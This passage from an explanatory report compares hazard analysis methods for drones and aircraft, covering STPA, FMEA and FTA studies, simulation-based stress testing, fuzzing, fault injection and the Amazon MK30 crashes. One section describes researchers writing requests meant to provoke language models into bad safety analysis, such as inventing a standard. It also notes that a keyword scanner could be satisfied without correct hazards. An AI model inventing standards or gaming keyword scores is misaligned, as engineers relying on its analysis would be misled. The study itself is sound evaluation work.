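A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equal, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For the share of requirements, the p-values were 0.001 for STPA against FTA, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA and 0.044 for FMEA against FTA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the most effective of the three, followed by FMEA.

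The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the p-values suggest, because it consists of only nine group lists, three for each method. Making three comparisons also raises the probability that at least one p-value is low by chance. The published p-values appear not to be corrected for this, since recalculating them from the published averages and spreads gives the same figures only when no correction is applied. A common correction multiplies each p-value by three, which leaves only the one for STPA against FTA below 0.05. For the share of types, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.6 for STPA against FMEA, so that difference could easily be chance.

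The shares also measure how much each group wrote, not how complete its list was. They add up to 100%, so a requirement found with all three methods counts three times in the total. If every group had found the same ten requirements and missed ninety others, each method's share would have been 33%.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner treat STPA as less efficient because it took significantly longer than the other two methods. But STPA's average share divided by its average time is about 10% higher than FMEA's and 45% higher than FTA's. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have added more with extra time.

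The students rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand, but they found STPA more applicable to the task than FMEA (p = 0.003), although the paper's abstract reports no significant difference. Most of the students described their experience of safety analysis as poor or middling, and an engineer with years of FMEA practice might have produced a much longer list.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also had a stake in STPA, since they presented a software tool for it, XSTAMPP, in 2015. The students did not know the hypotheses, which protects their lists from bias toward STPA. The sorting into types is less protected, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did it themselves and partly used Leveson's own classification of control flaws.

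### An FMEA that matched STPA

A later comparison gave a different result. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues studied a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. They did the study partly because people involved in developing STPA had carried out earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

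Sulaman had already applied STPA to the system. Beer, who had experience analysing safety-critical systems, then applied FMEA using the same documents, without reading the STPA results and with no time limit. The team sorted the findings into component, interaction, software, human and system errors, because STPA's developers claim it identifies these types. They concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results", and estimated both had taken about the same time.

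Beer's table included more than broken parts. In one row, the brakes fail to switch from automatic to manual control because the software mishandles a queue of events. In another, an attacker impersonates a measurement device. Beer looked for software defects, interface errors and timing problems as well as hardware faults, which probably explains much of the similarity. A student with two hours' training in FMEA would be less likely to think of all of these.

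Sulaman and colleagues had only one analyst per method, though, so differences in the analysts' skill could have hidden a difference between the methods. Sulaman also matched the two lists himself, although Beer checked the matches and found one more shared hazard.

Both studies may be right. STPA prompts analysts to consider late commands and missing feedback, which should help beginners most because experienced engineers may consider them anyway. Neither study tested this explanation. A test would require both beginners and experienced engineers to use each method.

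### An accident the analysts did not know about

*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for Finland's nuclear safety research programme, describes a comparison whose results could be checked against a real accident. The Electric Power Research Institute compared FTA, HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and other methods on a real reactor design. The accident had already happened at a plant of that design, but the analysts did not know about it. Only the STPA included that accident scenario.

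This is a better test than counting entries, because the accident shows that the scenario mattered. But the test used only one accident, and Teikari's source for the result is an introduction to STPA by Leveson and colleagues. Researchers could repeat the test with several drone accidents whose causes investigators have established, provided the analysts had not read about them.

Extra findings are not always important. Teikari also describes an STPA of a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear power plant in Canada. Engineers had previously analysed the system with FMEA. The STPA contained more hazards, failure modes and causes than the FMEA, but none of the additions was particularly significant. In a joint project between MIT and Japan's space agency, an STPA of an unmanned cargo spacecraft included all the causes in the existing fault trees and added others, such as delayed commands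 and delayed feedback.

In both cases, the STPA came after the older analysis. A second analysis of a system may benefit from the first, whichever method it uses. Teikari considered the experience with STPA very positive but wanted to see more experience from people other than Leveson and her students.

### Counting unequal items

The stall-warning system on an aircraft alerts the pilot when the wings are close to losing lift. It shakes the control column and, if the pilot doesn't respond, pushes the column forward. Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, applied three methods to a system of this kind developed in India:

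| Method | Items found | Items unique to the method |
|---|---|---|
| FHA | 8 failure conditions | 2 |
| FTA | 12 minimal cut sets | 3 |
| STPA | 31 unsafe control actions | 9 |

They describe the nine as critical hazards absent from the FHA and FTA. However, the totals are not comparable, because an FHA lists failure conditions, an FTA lists cut sets and an STPA lists unsafe control actions. On the delivery drone, "motors stop in the air" is one failure condition, but several commands could cause it, and each could be unsafe in several contexts. An STPA would therefore usually produce the longest list even if all three analysts understood the system equally well.

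The 31 entries also overlap. Six concern the pilot, and another six repeat them for the co-pilot. This is legitimate in STPA, which treats the co-pilot as a separate controller, but the repeated entries add no new kind of mistake. Three entries about adjusting the control surfaces also appear twice, with the same command, type and hazard. Without the co-pilot's entries and these repeats, the list has 22 entries.

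Nanda and colleagues give two examples of unsafe control actions that they say the FHA and FTA missed. In the first, the system does not alert the pilot to an error in the measured angle between the wing and the airflow (the angle of attack, or AoA). Yet their FHA table includes "Unannunciated AoA error" and rates it catastrophic. The STPA adds that the error happens during extreme manoeuvres, which could help a designer but is not a new hazard. The second example, in which an intermittent sensor causes the system to push the control column too late, is more convincing because the FHA covers the complete loss of this function but not a delay.

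The team also scored each method on six criteria, including hazard coverage and ease of use. STPA received 24 points out of 30, FTA 23 and FHA 19. A one-point lead on the team's own scale is no reason to prefer STPA to FTA. The team recommends using all three methods together.

최 and 이 (2025), in *드론 시스템의 사고 예방을 위한 위험원 분석 기법 비교*, applied FTA and STPA to drone systems and compared their procedures, results and potential for automation. They examined each method's strengths and limits for particular purposes and operating conditions, and used their findings to propose a practical guideline for drone safety. Such a guideline is more useful to a drone maker than a total of what each method finds, because the two methods are used to answer different questions.

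### Two companies with the same customer

Analysts also differ when they follow the same standard. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes two companies competing for a UK Ministry of Defence contract. Both analysed the safety of equipment for a land vehicle, starting from the same user requirements. They used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety work.

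An independent safety auditor compared the hazard lists halfway through the assessment, and a different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them at the end. The halfway figures here exclude optional features that the ministry later abandoned.

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by company 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by company 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
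| Different hazards found in total | 56 | 46 |

Even at the end, each company had missed hazards that the other had found. For example, only company 1 listed excessive vibration, and only company 2 listed inadequate ventilation. Experienced safety engineers overlooked these hazards even though neither takes unusual insight to identify. Some other differences arose because the companies had designed different equipment.

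Caseley and colleagues suggest that the overlap may have been greater at the end because the analyses had matured. The change of auditor could also have contributed. Company 2's list grew by eight hazards. If the company had only added hazards, and company 1 had matched them all, the overlap would have risen from 22 to 30. The other five shared hazards must come from entries that the companies replaced or reworded, or from an auditor who accepted looser matches.

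Matching entries takes judgement because the same problem can appear under different names. The auditors could easily pair "exposure to excessive noise" with "high audible noise level", although on a military vehicle the second phrase might also include noise that reveals the vehicle's position to an enemy. One company listed stress, poor training and inadequate electronic manuals separately, while the other had a single entry for human error.

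The companies also disagreed about severity. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, or about 66%. Their ratings differed by one class for seven hazards, by two classes for three hazards, and by three classes for two hazards. A three-class difference is the difference between negligible and catastrophic. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one design. Even a one-class difference could change the targets a design has to meet.

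Caseley and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation of HAZOP by Suokas, published in Finland in 1985. Suokas used three measures:

| Measure | Definition | HAZOP result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of all hazards found in the experiment that one analyst or team found | 100% in only one of three studies; as low as 50% when it included deviations and underlying conditions |
| Coverage | Share of the hazards the method is meant to find that analysts using it did find | 89% |
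| Validity | Share of the hazards in accident reports that analysts using the method found | 71% |

Validity is the most informative of these measures because it compares the analysis with real accidents. The HAZOP found 71% of the hazards in the accident reports. This figure may overstate its coverage, since some hazards may not yet have caused an accident. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so experience did not guarantee a more complete analysis.

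### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can also give a rough idea of how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many have marks.

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards on the delivery drone, team B finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. Team B has found 20 of team A's 40 hazards, or half. If it has also found half of all the hazards that exist, its 50 hazards imply a total of 100. In general, if the teams find *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards and share *N*₁₂, the estimate is

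*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ ÷ *N*₁₂

which here gives 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different hazards, so the estimate is that both have missed 30.

For the two defence companies, the halfway lists give an estimated total of 45 × 33 ÷ 22 = 67.5 hazards, about 11 more than they had found. The final lists give 40 × 41 ÷ 35 = 46.9, less than one more than the 46 they had found. Finding nearly every hazard would be an impressive result for any hazard analysis, but the estimate depends on the strong assumptions that the teams worked independently and that no hazard was much easier to find than another.

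In practice, some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose the drone has 100 hazards, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Each team independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which is 45 in total. On average, both teams would find the same 32 easy hazards and about half a hard one, so the estimated total is 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62. Together the teams have found about 57, so they would conclude that they had missed about five, but they have missed more than 40.

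Hazards that both teams overlook have the same effect. If neither team thinks of washing lines, that hazard adds nothing to any number in the formula. Caseley and colleagues list the common standard, similar staff and nearly equal effort as reasons for confidence in their results. These similarities make the comparison between the companies fairer, but they also make it more likely that both companies overlooked the same hazards. The estimate of 47 is therefore better read as a minimum.

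Other errors make the estimate too high. If the auditor had recognised only 30 of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have risen from 47 to 55. The estimate would also be too high if one team studied the drone's batteries and the other its cameras, because their lists would barely overlap even if both were thorough.

If two teams given the same task have only half of their hazards in common, a drone maker can tell that both lists are incomplete and that a third analysis would probably be worthwhile. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the lists are complete. A second team is expensive, although competitive contracts such as the defence one provide two analyses anyway.

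### Language models as analysts

Language models could provide a second list at much lower cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) cites several studies since 2023 in which researchers gave models parts of a hazard analysis, including a 2025 study of STPA with ChatGPT. The paper also tests a tool that divides an STPA between a model and ordinary software. The experiments cost tens of dollars in total.

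The model first proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. For every command in that structure, the software creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply, so it can't skip a type, although it can still leave a command out of the control structure.

The team ran the tool with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The systems were a car's automatic emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and the automatic landing of a fixed-wing drone. They repeated the analyses with every model except GPT-4o, and obtained these averages for the drone:

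| Model | Unsafe control actions | Standard deviation between runs | Scanner score out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 | 14 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 | 7 | 8.0 |

The totals do not show that Claude found three times as many dangers as Gemini, because they appear to include every slot, even those marked not applicable. They therefore depend on how many commands each model put in its control structure. Gemini's 72 slots correspond to 18 commands and Claude's 212 to about 53. Claude's control structure may cover more of the system or merely divide it into smaller pieces. Gemini's identical totals show that its output was repeatable, but it could have made the same omissions each time.

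The score in the last column comes from a program that searched the text for keywords associated with 21 good practices, such as writing measurable requirements and naming who is responsible for each one. A model could therefore score well by using the right keywords about the wrong hazard. To check the program, the team had GPT-4o judge a separate set of analyses of the tool itself. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it had written these analyses, so GPT-4o was judging some of its own work. Agreement between GPT-4o and the program was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

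Safety engineers did not independently score the analyses, a check that Tetteh and colleagues describe as the most important one still missing. Without those scores, readers can't tell how many of the proposed unsafe commands were realistic or how many important ones were left out.

A non-expert could spot some of the errors. DeepSeek's list of losses for the drone landing includes death or serious injury to "aircraft occupants", although an unmanned aircraft has none. Across the three systems, DeepSeek also gave eight answers that the tool could not read, for example because they were cut short. The tool recorded these as "not applicable" and logged the problem. An engineer who didn't read the log might take "not applicable" to mean that the command was safe, when nobody had analysed it.

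The team also wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as by encouraging a model to invent a safety standard or skip a type of unsafe command. Adding 21 specific rules to the instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general principles about being helpful and harmless made almost no difference. This is good evidence that detailed instructions improve how a model writes up an analysis, but not that they help it find more hazards. The same team also wrote both the rules and the marking scheme.

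All five models in the drone test are older than Claude Opus 4.8, which the team used to analyse two AI tools but not the drone. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. A better model could produce a longer and more convincing list, but its output would still be hard to judge because there would be no answer key to check it against.

Comparing two models' lists instead is difficult because the overlap depends on how items are matched. When GPT-4o and its smaller version analysed the tool, comparing words matched 22% of their unsafe control actions, while comparing meaning matched 75%. For two lists of 100 items each, the overlap formula would give estimated totals of about 455 and 133. Models trained on much of the same text may also miss the same items, which would make even a careful estimate too low. A model's list is more useful as a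 source of suggestions that engineers can check against the actual drone.

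## Finding failures by simulation and fault injection

If a language model suggests that the delivery drone might mistake loose wrapping for the ground, engineers can test this in a simulator. They can also use the simulator to look for failures that nobody has suggested. To do this, they give an algorithm the simulator, a precise definition of failure, and a set of disturbances such as gusts, sensor noise or late commands. The algorithm then tries sequences of disturbances until one causes the failure.

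For the delivery drone, the definition might be "the motors stop while the drone is more than half a metre above the ground". If the simulator includes loose objects and wind, the search could independently find the case of the hovering drone and the strip of wrapping. NASA's proposed CFHA instead uses simulation mainly to rate how severe a chosen fault would be.

### Why random testing is slow

The simplest approach is to draw disturbances at random, as often as they occur in real flights, and count the failures. If a failure has probability *p* per run, the standard error of the estimate after *N* runs, as a fraction of *p*, is

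√[(1 − *p*) ÷ (*Np*)]

Estimating a failure probability *p* with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 ÷ *p* simulation runs. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 10⁸ runs, which would contain about 100 failures.

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) reports that one detailed simulation of a drone flight can take several minutes. At three minutes each, 10⁸ runs would take one computer about 570 years, or a thousand computers about seven months, and the engineers might have to start again after a software update. About three million runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, but would still take one computer 17 years.

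Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers make the rare disturbances common in the simulator, then correct for the change when they calculate the result. Suppose the drone fails only when six independent circumstances coincide, each with a probability of 0.1. The failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. If the engineers raise each probability to 0.5, all six coincide in one run out of 64. Each failure then counts only as

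(0.1 ÷ 0.5)⁶ = 0.000064

of a failure, because the simulator produces that combination far more often than reality does. The estimate is still correct on average, since 0.000064 ÷ 64 = 10⁻⁶, but a 10% standard error now takes only 6,300 runs. At three minutes each, that is 13 days.

The engineers have to know which circumstances to make more common. Suppose the drone has a second failure, also with a probability of 10⁻⁶, that occurs only when none of the six circumstances is present. All six are absent in 53% of real flights but only one in 64 simulated ones, so the second failure is 34 times rarer in the simulator. The 6,300 runs would almost certainly miss it. The engineers would then report half the true failure probability, with a small standard error that makes the estimate look reliable.

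### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that importance sampling doesn't use how a failure develops step by step. They instead use reinforcement learning to control the disturbances rather than the drone itself.

The state is the situation in the simulator at one moment, including the drone's position and speed. The action is the disturbance for the next moment, such as a gust from the left. The program then receives a reward:

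| Point in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in failure | A fixed bonus |
| The run ends without failure | Minus the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing |
| Any earlier step | The logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

The miss distance helps the search improve before it has found any failures. For a collision, it can be the smallest gap between two aircraft. The right measure is less obvious for a drone that stops its motors in the air, but the analyst could measure how close the lasers came to indicating touchdown for the required fifth of a second. Without such a measure, the program receives the same large penalty for every safe run and learns more slowly.

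Adding the disturbances' log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable one. For example, three gusts with a probability of 0.1 each add up to −6.9, while a single gust with a probability of 10⁻⁵ scores −11.5. If both cause a crash, the search ranks the three more likely gusts higher. This is useful because a strong enough gust can bring down almost any drone, so engineers would learn little from crashes caused by extreme wind. The bonus for finding a failure has to be large enough to outweigh these penalties, or a calm flight with no failure would score best.

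Lee and colleagues used an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search, which records the disturbances it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch, it either adds a new disturbance or repeats the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

where *Q* is the average total reward that has followed this disturbance, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried the disturbance there, and *c* is a constant. The second term is larger for disturbances that the algorithm has rarely tried, so it continues to explore while spending most of its runs on the promising ones. When it reaches the end of the recorded tree, it completes the run with random disturbances.

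The algorithm doesn't need access to the internals of the software it is testing. Instead of choosing each gust directly, it can choose seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds produces the same run, so the algorithm can return to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that using seeds avoids the need to control every part of a complicated simulator explicitly.

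### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace TCAS. ACAS X instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers defined failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet (30 metres) vertically and 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally of each other. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three.

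| Aircraft in the encounter | Searches | Runs per search | Searches that found a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |

Random sampling found no near-collisions in the two-aircraft encounters when it had the same computing time. The algorithm steers every encounter towards a collision, so the 18% of searches that found a near-collision is not an accident rate. In the other 82 searches, a near-collision may have been impossible from the starting positions, or the algorithm may have missed it.

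The team grouped the two-aircraft cases by hand. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft. Others involved fast turns, sudden dives, or a pilot who first manoeuvred against the instruction. Most cases had several causes.

The three-aircraft searches exposed a weakness in the design of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then receive the same instruction and gain no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without being guided toward it.

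Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, which came from 10 of the positions, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, which came from 22. The result agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall, although the counts depend on where and how long the algorithm searches. Before an update, a drone maker could use the same comparison to look for gardens where the new landing software fails and the old version does not.

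The simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots never permanently ignored an instruction. These searches therefore could not find a near-collision caused by a poor radar reading or a pilot's refusal to comply.

### Obstacles in the path of PX4

Much of the research on drones uses PX4, a free autopilot program. As *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) explains, PX4 can fly a virtual drone in a simulator such as Gazebo, which sends PX4 simulated sensor data. An add-on called PX4-Avoidance uses cameras to steer around obstacles. Since 2024, researchers have competed to write programs that place boxes in the drone's path and make it fly dangerously close to them (within 1.5 metres).

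Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, trained a small neural network to predict how close a drone would come to two boxes, so that they could run fewer slow simulations. They generated many arrangements of the boxes and simulated only a varied set that the network rated as dangerous. Of the 900 simulated flights, 375 (42%) were dangerous, compared with 265 of 2,716 (about 10%) from the random generator that supplied the training data.

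The method saves fewer simulations once the training flights are counted. The training flights and the 900 guided flights total 3,616 simulations, while a random generator with a 10% success rate would have needed about 3,840 to find 375 dangerous flights. The method becomes worthwhile when engineers reuse the network on further missions, as the design intended. But on two of the three competition missions, the network's typical errors were 1.35 and 1.46 metres, almost as large as the danger threshold. These missions crossed the obstacle area two or three times, whereas the training mission crossed it once.

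Shrinah and colleagues compared their method with the 2026 competition entries under that year's rules. The third column shows the typical distance between each flight path and the one most similar to it, so a higher number means more variety.

| Generator | Dangerous flights among those scored | Variety of flight paths, by mission |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
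| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 14.4 to 39.6 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 1.0 to 4.3 |

Shrinah and colleagues' generator produced the most varied obstacles on all three missions, yet the drone flew similar paths around them. They suggest that the boxes were too small and too restricted in position to change the route much. Their generator might suit an engineer who wants many examples of one weakness, but TLQD might be better for finding different weaknesses. TLQD's high score doesn't establish that it found more failure modes, though, because the score also counts safe flights.

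The competition's scoring also affects what the programs look for. A test scores more if the drone comes closer to a box, and less if it takes longer or uses more boxes. Doubling the number of boxes divides the score by four. This rewards simple, quick failures, which are easy to study, over ones that need a complicated scene. Of the 900 flights, 73 reached the 500-second time limit. The method did not count these as dangerous, although a delivery drone that can't finish its route may run out of battery.

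Language models can also help choose tests. *UAVBench* (2025) contains drone scenarios written by a language model, each with a risk score and details such as airspace, weather, radio limits and injected faults. Shrinah and colleagues describe another tool, SaFliTe, in which a language model predicts whether a test will be interesting from a safety objective and the drone's current state. A wrong prediction may waste only one simulation, so these models don't have to be very reliable to be useful. Simulation can show that a suggestion is bad, but it can't reveal a dangerous scenario that the model never suggested.

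### Commands at the wrong moment

Fuzzing means running a program many times with varied or unexpected inputs. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) applied it to people's interactions with drones. During a test flight in 2023, the researchers' own autonomous drone had crossed a geofence, a virtual boundary, and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres), above the legal limit of 400 feet. The remote pilot had not set what the drone should do at the boundary and had left the throttle in the wrong position.

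They varied the flight mode, throttle, wind, geofence settings and pilot's actions, which gave about 160,000 combinations before varying the timing. They ran 700 tests with software acting as the pilot, then selected 29 for two researchers to repeat with a real handheld controller and a simulated drone. They judged 19 of the 29 problematic and identified eight types of weakness. In one type, the onboard software did not detect that the pilot had taken over, so it kept sending its own commands.

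Another weakness had looked like pilot error. PX4 required the throttle to be fully down when the motors started, but a pilot who took over later needed it in the middle to avoid an immediate descent. The team had therefore asked pilots to move it during takeoff, but pilots under pressure often set it slightly wrong. The engineers changed the software so the drone could take off with the throttle already in the middle, and a real flight confirmed that the change worked.

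A later tool, SaFUZZ, tests how a drone's mission software, autopilot and pilot hand over control to each other. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that the same group had developed over eight years. An engineer specifies the commands, flight phases, delays and weather to combine. After each simulated flight, a decision tree classifies the result as a pass, a failure or an invalid test.

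| What the tests varied | Runs | Failing runs | Distinct cases | False alarms among the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot takes control in different phases of flight | 3,600 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Commands to hover, land or return, with wind and sensor interference | 6,480 | 56 | 5 | 2 |
| Geofence breaches combined with pilot commands | 1,080 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 11,160 | 77 | 11 | 3 |

The runs took 248 hours. In 18 months of ordinary testing, the developers had found only one of the eight real failures that the search revealed.

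In one of the eight, the drone did not respond to a pilot who tried to take control during takeoff. SaFUZZ repeated the test 20 times at each of three ranges of delay before the command. The command failed every time within the first second, 65% of the time between one and five seconds, and never after five seconds. The cause was the flight mode, not the delay itself. PX4 begins takeoff in one mode and then switches to another, and the pilot's command worked only after the switch. SaFUZZ can turn a pattern like this into a small fault tree, which is more useful to a programmer than a list of failing delays. In this tree, the failure requires both the takeover command and the earlier mode.

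### Injecting sensor faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce faults to see how a system responds. Khan, Ivaki and Madeira, in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, injected faults into PX4's inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration with accelerometers and rotation with gyroscopes. They simulated ten missions over Valencia and used seven kinds of fault, such as frozen, random or zero readings. They applied each fault to the accelerometer, the gyroscope or both, for 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. This gave 10 × 7 × 3 × 4 = 840 faulty flights, which they compared with ten normal ones.

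The drone completed 42.5% of its missions when the accelerometer froze, but only 5% when the accelerometer gave random readings and 2.5% when the gyroscope did. It completed none when both sensors froze or both gave random readings. Longer faults were generally worse, and the drone completed only about 10% of missions with a 30-second fault.

Khan and colleagues counted a mission as complete only if the drone neither crashed nor activated a failsafe, an automatic emergency response, so these figures are not crash rates. A drone that detected the fault and landed safely counted as a failure, just like one that fell on a street. The two outcomes may be equally bad for a hospital waiting for blood, but an FHA would give them very different severities.

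The faults came from published accounts of how these sensors fail, so the experiment could reveal new effects but no new kind of sensor fault. This makes fault injection a good check on an FMEA. For example, the delivery drone's table lists a hard landing as the predicted effect of a frozen height reading, and engineers could freeze the reading in the simulator to see whether the drone lands hard.

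The timing of a fault matters too. Khan and colleagues injected every fault 90 seconds after takeoff, so their tests would miss a sensor failure that is dangerous only at touchdown. *Avis* (2021) describes a tool that tracks the autopilot's flight mode changes, schedules sensor failures at different moments, and records the combinations it has tried to avoid repeating them.

Engineers can also inject faults into a real drone. According to PX4's *System Failure Injection*, the autopilot has a built-in function for this, which is off by default. *RflyMAD* (2023) describes real quadcopter flights in which researchers changed PX4's code to add false values to its sensor signals or multiply the signals by them. The sensors still work, but the autopilot receives readings that a broken sensor might send.

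### From failing runs to failure modes

A search can produce hundreds of failing runs with the same cause, so engineers need to group them. SaFUZZ represents each failing run as a row of numbers, with categories such as flight mode coded as zeros and ones. It then uses *k*-means clustering, which divides the rows into *k* groups and minimises the squared distances between each row and the centre of its group. The engineers increase *k* until adding another group barely reduces these distances. They then examine the run nearest each group's centre and the run farthest from it, because the farthest run may not belong in the group.

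The arithmetic is objective, but the engineers choose its inputs. If they describe each run by its weather, they will get groups of weather conditions. If they describe it by the drone's path, crashes with different causes may end up in the same group. Suppose the delivery drone's motors stop in the air in three simulated runs, once because of a wet laser, once because of a strip of wrapping and once because of a hedge. An engineer would record one failure mode if grouping by outcome and three if grouping by cause. A designer might record one, because pressure switches in the landing legs could prevent all three. A maintenance team would want the wet laser listed separately.

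SaFUZZ reported three separate false alarms, but these also had a single cause. The decision tree did not account for PX4 treating several different commands as the same flight mode. Correcting that part of the tree removed all three.

People also disagree about which runs are failures. In the HIFuzz study, four reviewers initially agreed on only 17 of the 29 tests. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that stops the motors. One drone landed immediately, one flew home, and one counteracted the pilot's command and crashed. The reviewers eventually classed the flight home as problematic because the pilot had not asked for it, although nothing was damaged.

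One researcher first sorted the problems into eight categories. The reviewers removed two of these, "fly-away" and "failure to land", because they described what the drone did rather than what had gone wrong between it and the pilot. They then added two others, bringing the total back to eight. Another team could reasonably have kept "fly-away", a category that an accident investigator would look for.

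### Simulated failures on a real drone

Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six of SaFUZZ's eight real failures at an outdoor test site, using a hexacopter, a drone with six rotors. They left out one that depended on satellite signals they could not control and one that might have caused a crash on landing.

| Failure in the simulator | Result on the real drone |
|---|---|
| Ignores "land" while hovering | Started to land, then continued to the next waypoint |
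| Ignores the pilot's takeover during takeoff | Ignored it and took off |
| Switches back and forth between landing and its mission | Did the same and nearly crashed before the pilot intervened |
| Ignores "return home" during takeoff | Ignored it |
| Delays the pilot's takeover after a geofence breach | Responded correctly |
| Ignores the pilot's takeover after a geofence warning | Responded correctly |

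Four of the six failures were therefore real. The other two involved the geofence, which also behaved inconsistently outdoors and often triggered earlier than expected. The team concluded that the simulator represented geofences poorly. That is probably right, although a small number of flights can also miss an intermittent failure.

A simulator can also fail to reproduce a fault that a real drone has. For several months, the HIFuzz team had a takeoff fault that appeared in about one in seven real takeoffs but never in simulation. If the simulator had reproduced it at that rate, 30 simulated takeoffs would have had a 99% chance of revealing it. Because the simulator did not reproduce the fault, neither more runs nor a better search algorithm would have helped.

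## What accident investigations found

When simulation misses a fault, engineers may learn of it only when a real aircraft crashes. Investigators can then use flight data to work out what the software registered before the crash, whether a part had broken and which assumption was wrong. Engineers can also check whether any of their analyses could have listed the failure beforehand. Several of the best-documented cases involve Amazon's MK30 delivery drone.

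### Two landings in mid-air

Delivery drones have also registered false touchdowns in real flights. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, which reproduces a Bloomberg investigation, describes two cases on 16 December 2024 at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. An MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad, but cut the power to all six propellers while it was still 217 feet (66 metres) up. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Both drones had wrongly registered a landing because of false readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

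According to the NTSB's probable cause finding, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" led to a loss of engine power. The phrase "loss of engine power" could mislead someone searching the records for engine failures, because the software cut power to the motors. No published account mentions a broken part. The failed assumption was that the drone could still measure its height correctly after the update.

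Analysts could have identified this failure mode with any of the methods described so far. An FHA would include "motors stop in the air", an FMEA would include "reports touchdown while airborne", and an STPA would include the command to stop the motors during flight. Engineers could also have tested the drone's response in one simulated flight by injecting a reading of zero height at 60 metres. It would have been harder to predict that this update would produce such readings. Even an analyst who had listed the failure mode would have needed to reconsider its likelihood after the software changed.

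A remote supervisor could hardly have helped, because an object dropped from 66 metres reaches the ground in about four seconds.

The second crash came four minutes after the first, which strongly suggests a shared cause, because two unrelated failures of this kind so close together would be extremely unlikely. A fleet running the same software in the same place can fail together, though engineers usually look for common causes among the parts of one aircraft.

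The crashes happened on a closed range during tests of the update, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The flight tests revealed a problem that the earlier analysis had missed, and no one was hurt.

### The removed switches

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, which were metal prongs under the drone that pushed in when it touched the ground. One of SupplyChainBrain's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30's design, and three people familiar with the matter said that this backup might have prevented the crashes.

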